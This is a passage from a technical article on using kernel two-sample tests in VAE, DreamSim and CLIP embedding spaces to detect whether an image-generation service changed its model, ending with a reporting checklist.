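With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses a cut-off of 0.0167 for every space, the test would have rejected only in the VAE latents. The DreamSim p-value is close to its cut-off of 0.025, so the number of relabellings matters. With 999 relabellings, a p-value near 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.004, so a second run could easily give a value above 0.025. With 9,999, the standard error is 0.0014.

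Calculating the maximum statistic requires the individual relabellings, not just the three p-values. But a version that uses the smallest p-value in place of the largest standardised distance would give a p-value between 0.004, if the spaces overlapped completely, and 0.012, if they hardly overlapped. Either way, the studio can say that the images have changed.

What kind of change the results support depends on which spaces reject:

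| Spaces that reject | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|
| None | No detected change, which means only as much as the positive controls allow |
| VAE only | A change of colour, sharpness or position, perhaps too slight for people to notice |
| DreamSim, with or without the VAE | A change in appearance, probably of a kind that people can see |
| CLIP, with or without DreamSim | A change of subject or style that ordinary variation in layout and colour masks in the latents, or a trace of file processing |
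| CLIP and the VAE | A change of both content and appearance, or different file processing |
| All three | A broad change, such as a new model or automatic rewriting of prompts |

The studio's results could be explained by a new decoder, stronger sharpening, a shift in colour, or a new model that renders the same subjects slightly differently. The p-value of 0.30 in CLIP doesn't show that the content stayed the same. To argue that, the studio would need a positive control in which it altered, say, a tenth of the prompts and the CLIP test reliably detected the change. Two sets of images from January, saved a week apart, would also help as a negative control for ordinary variation in the service.

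To tell whether the decoder or the content changed, the studio needs a comparison that holds one of them fixed. Some services accept a random seed, a number that determines the starting noise. If the same prompt and seed always gave the same picture in January, the studio can repeat January's prompts and seeds in June. A new decoder would alter only colour and fine detail, whereas a new diffusion model would usually change the subjects or layout.

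If the studio doesn't have the seeds, it can take an open model, generate two independent sets of latents from the same prompts, and decode each set with a different version of the decoder. Running the three tests on these images shows what results a change of decoder alone produces. If January's decoder is public, Pandey's test of a second pass through the autoencoder is more direct.

A space built for the purpose might serve the studio better than any of these three. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) trained a detector on 100,000 images from one generator to recognise images from any other. Its first layer suppresses a picture's content and keeps noise-like traces. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the original generator's images, it caught 92.6 percent of images from other versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector built on CLIP vectors caught 1.7 percent, barely above its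 false-alarm rate. Those detectors judged one image at a time, so a two-sample test on 200 CLIP vectors could do much better, but the result is still a reason not to rely on CLIP alone for this claim.

The detector also caught 81 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made with 10 denoising steps instead of 20. Yao and Juarez concentrate on single images partly because a provider could mix old and new images to weaken a test on a whole batch. MMD² is especially vulnerable to this. If the service sent one request in ten to the new model, MMD² between January and June would be only a hundredth of its value after a complete switch. No test of the images can reveal whether a change was innocent, so the studio's contract would have to specify which changes the service may make without notice.

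### A reporting checklist

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that every kernel distance come with its sample size and the changes it can detect at that size. A full report of a two-sample test on images should state:

1. The claim in words, with the changes that should count and those that should not.
2. The exact version of the embedding, any scaling or reduction of its vectors, and the reason it suits the claim.
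3. Any known part the embedding played in building, training or selecting the generator.
4. The reference set, the number of images per group, and how each group was resized, cropped and saved.
5. The kernel, its bandwidth, and the number and type of relabellings.
6. Which of these choices came before the results, and every other space the analyst tried.
7. The results of the negative controls, and the smallest planted change that the test reliably detected.
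8. The p-value in each space before and after correction, with an effect size calibrated in the same space.
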